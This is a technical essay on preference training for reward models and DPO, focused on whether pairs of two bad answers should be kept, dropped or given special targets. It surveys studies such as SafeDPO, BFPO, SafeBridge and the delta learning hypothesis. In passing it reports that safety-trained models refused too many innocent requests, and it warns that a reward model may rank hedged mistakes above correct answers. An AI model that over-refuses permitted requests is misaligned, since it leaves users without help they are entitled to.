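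### Are absolute labels too noisy?

A common objection to these methods is that people are better at comparing responses than at grading them. A strict rater may give C a 0 where a lenient one gives it a 2. When one person compares C with D, their strictness applies to both and cancels out.

The figures from Wang and colleagues give this objection limited support. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.878 for the cleaned preferences and 0.791 for helpfulness ratings, but only 0.489 for the raw preferences. The high agreement after cleaning is hardly surprising, because the cleaning kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, and then dropped the 22% that averaged out to no preference.

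Ratings miss fine distinctions. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. If C and D both get a 0, the rating can't show that C is less bad. This supports collecting comparisons in addition to ratings.

Agreement also depends on how clear the question is. Crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when Dai and colleagues asked for one overall preference, but 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when asked about each separately. A vague request for a rating from 0 to 4 would probably also lower agreement, and a narrow question such as "Is the deadline correct?" should raise it.

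Random label errors are less worrying than consistent ones because they average out when a network trains on thousands of prompts. The matched training in Poolwise improved selection across prompts even though its ratings were noisy. But even a few consistent errors can do damage. Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request, and they corrected about 572 such labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. Without the correction, the smaller model's accuracy at preferring a justified refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

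Cost is harder to compare, because none of these studies gives a price per label. Dai and colleagues paid an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour and collected three to six responses per prompt. Six responses need six safety labels but form 15 pairs, so adding labels to a dataset of full rankings requires relatively few extra judgements. With only two responses per prompt, each comparison needs two labels.

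For factual answers, the main difficulty with absolute labels may be the expertise they require. An annotator who knows only that appeals have deadlines can choose C over D, but to label C unacceptable, they have to know or look up that the limit is 28 days. Absolute labels are thus hardest to collect for plausible wrong answers, which comparisons are also least likely to expose.

### Above the bar, but by how much?

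Even if zero marks the bar for acceptability perfectly reliably, scores don't put the quality of answers to different prompts on one scale. Suppose a poem has a value of 4 and the bar for poems is 2, while a legal answer has a value of 7 and its bar is 6. With an outside option, an answer's score is its value minus the bar, so the poem scores 2 and the legal answer scores 1. A cutoff at zero correctly accepts both. But selecting the highest-scoring answers across prompts would pick the poem first, although the legal answer has the higher value.

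The size of the score also reflects how much people agree, so a less controversial response can score higher without being better. If 99% of people would accept a bland but harmless reply, its score relative to the bar is log(99/1) = 4.6. If 80% would accept a brilliant essay on a divisive subject, it scores log(80/20) = 1.4.

Ratings come closer to a common scale, because "mostly helpful" is supposed to mean the same thing for every prompt. But raters may still expect more of an answer to a simple question than of an answer to a hard one, in which case their ratings depend on a bar that varies by prompt, just as *b*(*x*) does. A developer who needs to compare quality across prompts would have to ask annotators for that comparison directly, for example by showing them the legal answer and the poem side by side and asking which is the better response to its own prompt.

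## Should pairs of two bad answers be kept, dropped or treated differently?

A developer who knows that C and D both give the wrong deadline can train on the pair like any other, throw it out, or change how the loss treats it. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself on the pairs, so conclusions about reward models often have to be inferred from their results.

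DPO replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)), which measures how much likelier an answer is than under the reference model. This works because at the optimum of reinforcement learning the true reward equals that quantity plus β log *Z*(*x*), which depends only on the prompt and so cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's.

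A language model's probabilities must add up to 1, so if training on a both-bad pair makes both C and D less likely, other answers become more likely, perhaps including the correct one. In a reward model, lowering two scores doesn't automatically raise any other score.

### Reasons to drop them

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues excluded votes for "Neither response is valid", and its successor dropped every sample with even one such vote. In all other cases, Wang and colleagues made annotators pick a winner so that they would look closely at small differences.

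A Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner, so it can't use votes without one. This limitation is not a reason to exclude pairs of bad answers from training when one answer is clearly better than the other.

Language models often can't tell which of two wrong answers is less wrong. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, using tasks where the error can be roughly measured. If the shortest route through a network has length 5, for example, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11. When comparing two answers directly, Llama 3 8B was right 49.6% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4o was right 56.2% of the time, or 62.4% after Yao and colleagues discarded judgments that changed when the answers were swapped. When GPT-4o graded the answers instead, its accuracy was 70.9% on the tenth of pairs with the largest grade differences. A developer who relies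 on machine labels has good reason to drop most both-bad pairs and keep only those with large grade differences.

Work on safety offers a different reason to drop these pairs. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts DPO to data that mark each response as safe or unsafe. It swaps the two responses if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) follows the same rule and explains why. Its reward is a response's helpfulness, minus a large penalty *K* if the response is unsafe. At the optimum, this reward changes a response's probability through the factor *e*<sup>reward/β</sup>. Suppose two unsafe responses have helpfulness 3 and 1, with *K* = 10 and β = 1. Their factors are about 0.0009 and 0.0001, compared with 1 for a safe response of helpfulness 0. Subtracting *K* from both leaves their order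 unchanged, but Nguyen and colleagues conclude that learning it is useless because the model should almost never give either response.

Keeping such pairs creates a further problem here because the labels record which response is more *helpful*, and the more helpful of two answers to a dangerous request may well be the more harmful one.

This argument is sound for a language model that can learn to give a safe answer instead. It doesn't apply to a reward model used for best-of-*n*, which has to rank whatever the chatbot produces. If all the candidates are unsafe, the user sees the one the reward model ranks highest.

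The practical effect of dropping the pairs is also unclear. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF with ordinary DPO, which has no rule for discarding pairs, and with SafeDPO. Both methods produced very harmless models that refused too many innocent requests and wrote worse answers. If discarding the pairs had a large effect, we might expect the two methods to differ more, though SafeDPO also swaps labels and adds a safety margin, which could hide the effect.

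### Does the winner have to be good?

Another argument for dropping C over D is that C is a poor example to learn from. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to sort five answers to each prompt from best to worst, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. These are its scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, with prompts from two datasets:

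| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |

With UltraFeedback, improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while improving the rejected answer from worst to high subtracted only 2.9. In a separate test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers fixed and replaced the rejected ones to widen the gap in quality, which added at most 1.4 points.

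Even so, training on pairs that preferred a "low" answer to the worst one doubled the untrained model's score. With Open Assistant 2, these pairs helped less and lowered accuracy at following instructions from 74.3% to 66.5%. "Low" is also relative to the other four answers, so many of these pairs may contain an acceptable response.

The quality of the chosen answer matters in DPO partly because DPO can act like imitation of that answer. Pan and colleagues show that if the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected ones come from the model in training, DPO approximately reduces to fine-tuning on the chosen answers. In their experiments, this kind of DPO scored 37.6 on the chat test, and fine-tuning on the same chosen answers scored 35.8.

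A reward model doesn't write answers, so it has nothing to imitate, and the quality of the chosen answer should matter less for it. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this. It found that text quality in a preference dataset affected DPO more than reinforcement learning with a reward model. For DPO, it proposes discarding samples that are worse than what the model in training already writes.

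Pukdee and colleagues argue that what a reward model learns also depends on which comparisons its data contain. In best-of-*N* data, the gap that the model learns between two responses grows with the share of sampled answers whose quality lies between them. Suppose *N* = 4 and the rejected response is a separate single sample. If C beats 50% of the chatbot's answers and D beats 10%, the gap is 3 log 5, or 4.8. If more answers fall between them, so that C beats 70%, the gap rises to 5.8. A developer who wants a reward model to distinguish bad answers from worse ones should sample many answers of quality between the two, however poor they are.

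### Training on wrong answers only

Yao and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on wrong answers alone. They sampled ten answers to each question, removed the correct ones, and used DPO on 4,000 pairs in which one answer was less wrong than the other. The share of correct answers rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points across four tasks and several ways of labeling the pairs, and the remaining wrong answers became less wrong.

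The gains depended heavily on the task. This table compares the share of correct answers after training on different pairs, with GPT-4o's clearest verdicts as the labels for wrong over wrong:

| Training pairs | Filling in missing facts | Commonsense | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 66.9% | 14.2% |
| Wrong over wrong | 58.4% | 68.1% | 29.2% |
| Half of each | 66.5% | 68.7% | 13.7% |
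| Right over wrong | 80.5% | 69.2% | 15.3% |

For missing facts, pairs with a right answer worked far better. For shortest paths, training on pairs of wrong answers alone doubled the share of correct answers and beat both alternatives. The test sets had only about 40 to 60 questions each, so some of these differences could be noise. In particular, it is hard to explain why mixing in right answers would eliminate the gain on shortest paths.

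It is also puzzling that better labels didn't help more. When Yao and colleagues labeled the shortest-path pairs by the true lengths, accuracy rose only to 18.2%. Across tasks, label accuracy didn't correlate significantly with the increase in correct answers. The pairs with the clearest verdicts may have been more useful, but some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with which answer was ranked higher. On two related tasks that the model hadn't trained on, the share of correct answers rose by just 0.2 percentage points.

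Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) provide a control for this result in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a weaker 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, the average fell to 63.2 instead, so the direction of the preference mattered.

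Their main experiment used the same starting model as Pan and colleagues. That model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. The chosen answers came from a small Qwen model that averaged 57.5, and the rejected ones from a smaller Qwen model that averaged 45.8. Training on these pairs raised the starting model's average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after training on its original dataset, which used answers from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge. When the chosen answers came from the model that averaged 45.8 and the rejected ones from a model that averaged 34.3, the starting model's average still rose to 59.3.

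But answers that are "weaker than the model in training" can still be acceptable. GPT-4o rated the chosen answers in the best of these datasets 3.98 out of 5 on average, so most of the pairs probably didn't consist of two bad answers.

Geng and colleagues conclude that once the chosen answers are about as good as the model's own, improving them further does little, which seems to contradict Pan and colleagues. Much of the conflict comes from what each group measured. In the UltraFeedback experiment, replacing low-quality chosen answers with the best ones added 10.7 points on the chat test but only 1.1 on mathematics and 0.9 on following instructions. Geng and colleagues average over many such benchmarks. On the chat test alone, their results also depended strongly on which model wrote the chosen answers. The score was 15.8 with answers from the weaker Qwen model and 36.1 with answers from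 the stronger one.

### Why a difference can help when neither answer is worth copying

Imitating C would teach a model everything about C, including the false deadline. A preference loss uses only the difference between C and D, so whatever they have in common cancels out.

Geng and colleagues analyse this in a simple classifier, where each model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true direction θ\*. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, θ<sub>c</sub>, to those of a worse one, θ<sub>r</sub>. On average, training moves the student along θ<sub>c</sub> − θ<sub>r</sub>. If all the vectors have length 1,

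$$\langle \theta_c-\theta_r,\ \theta^*\rangle=\cos(\theta_c,\theta^*)-\cos(\theta_r,\theta^*)$$

which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better, however bad both are.

Suppose the cosines are 0.5 and 0.1, so that the teachers label 67% and 53% of cases correctly, and the student's cosine is 0.8, which makes it 79.5% accurate. Suppose also that the errors of all three point in unrelated directions. Adding a multiple of θ<sub>c</sub> − θ<sub>r</sub> to the student then gives:

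| Multiple added | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% |
| 0.1 | 79.9% |
| 0.3 | 78.9% |
| 1 | 72.0% |

Comparisons between the answers of two teachers can improve a student that is better than both, whereas imitating the better teacher would pull the student's performance towards 67%. But too much training makes the student pick up the teachers' errors. Geng and colleagues prove that, with enough dimensions, the errors are usually nearly unrelated, so a moderate amount of training very probably helps.

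In another of their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Using DPO to prefer three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. The model had learned to add headings but not when to stop. A reward model can make the same mistake with hedging if it learns to prefer hedged answers from pairs of wrong answers, then applies that preference to right ones.

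The cancellation also limits what C over D can teach, because the two answers share their most serious flaw. Wrong answers are more useful when the less wrong ones are closer to a method that works. A model that learns to prefer shorter routes may start to find the shortest one, but learning to prefer one wrong deadline over another doesn't lead it to the right one. This may be why wrong answers alone did so much better on shortest paths than on missing facts.

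Like the classifier, a simple reward model learns from differences, so the same reasoning should apply to it, but none of these experiments tested this on a reward model.

### Giving two unsafe answers their own target

Some methods keep both-bad pairs but change what the model learns from them. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, start from data that show which response is more helpful and whether each is safe. They rank a helpful safe response highest, then an unhelpful safe one, then an unhelpful unsafe one, and put a helpful unsafe one last because it contains the most usable harmful detail. Each pair gets a target for how strongly the model should favour the more helpful response:

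| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target | Target if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 3/2 − α | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 1 − α | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −α | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1/2 − α | −1 |

A negative target means the model should favour the *less* helpful response. For two unsafe responses, this reverses the annotators' preference, but by a smaller margin than when the less helpful response is safe. The loss is the squared distance from the target, so it is smallest at a finite gap between the two responses, whereas the ordinary loss on a single label keeps falling as the gap widens.

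The ranking requires α to be between 0 and 1, but Zhang and colleagues recommend negative values in the text. In their formula, a negative α would teach the model to favour the more helpful of two unsafe responses.

If we used these targets for a reward model, they would fix the direction and size of the gap but not the level.

A method called SafeBridge does act on the level. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, designed it for language models that pass text through the same layers several times. Write *q* for the DPO score of a response, and let *s* be +1 if the response is safe and −1 if it is unsafe. After each pass that it supervises, the basic loss is

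$$(1-\lambda)\big[-\log\sigma(q_c-q_r)\big]+\lambda\big[\log(1+e^{1-s_cq_c})+\log(1+e^{1-s_rq_r})\big]$$

The first part is ordinary DPO, and the second adjusts each response's score separately. Suppose both responses are unsafe, both scores are 0 and λ is 0.5. DPO alone would raise the chosen response's score by 0.5 times the step size and lower the rejected one's by the same amount. In the same units, the combined loss lowers the chosen response's score by 0.12 and the rejected one's by 0.62, so both responses become less likely.

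On plainly harmful requests, the smaller of the two models tested gave harmful replies 3.9% of the time with SafeBridge, 13.2% with SafeDPO and 17.7% with DPO. SafeBridge also changes the model's architecture and coordinates the separate passes, so we can't tell how much the treatment of unsafe pairs contributed.

The second part of the loss closely resembles the safety labels in Dai and colleagues' cost model, so this approach should carry over to reward models more easily than the others. However, a score of zero marks the threshold for acceptability in a reward model with acceptability labels, while in DPO it means that an answer is as likely as it was before training. An answer that was very common before DPO can therefore score below zero and still be common.

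### Matching the policy to the use

If a reward model only ranks answers to the same prompt, a developer should generally keep both-bad pairs, as long as the order is reliable and reflects the right standard. When both answers are harmful, a "less harmful" label is useful, but a "more helpful" label may favor the more harmful answer. Dropping both-bad pairs would have removed 35% of Llama 2's safety data, mostly from prompts where the chatbot struggled to produce anything safe and choosing the least bad answer mattered most. The data also need comparisons between the winners of these pairs and acceptable answers, so that the reward model doesn't rank a well-hedged mistake above a correct answer.

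If the reward model has to decide whether an answer is acceptable, neither keeping nor dropping pairs of two bad answers is enough, because ordinary comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. The model also has to be trained on acceptability labels. A developer who can reliably drop these pairs already has such labels, because identifying the pairs requires judging both responses unacceptable. Training on those labels makes more sense than discarding them with the pairs.

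Pairs of bad answers could also be useful when annotators can't say which answer is worse. The votes that HelpSteer2-Preference excluded don't help rank two answers, but a loss with an outside option could use them to push both scores below zero.
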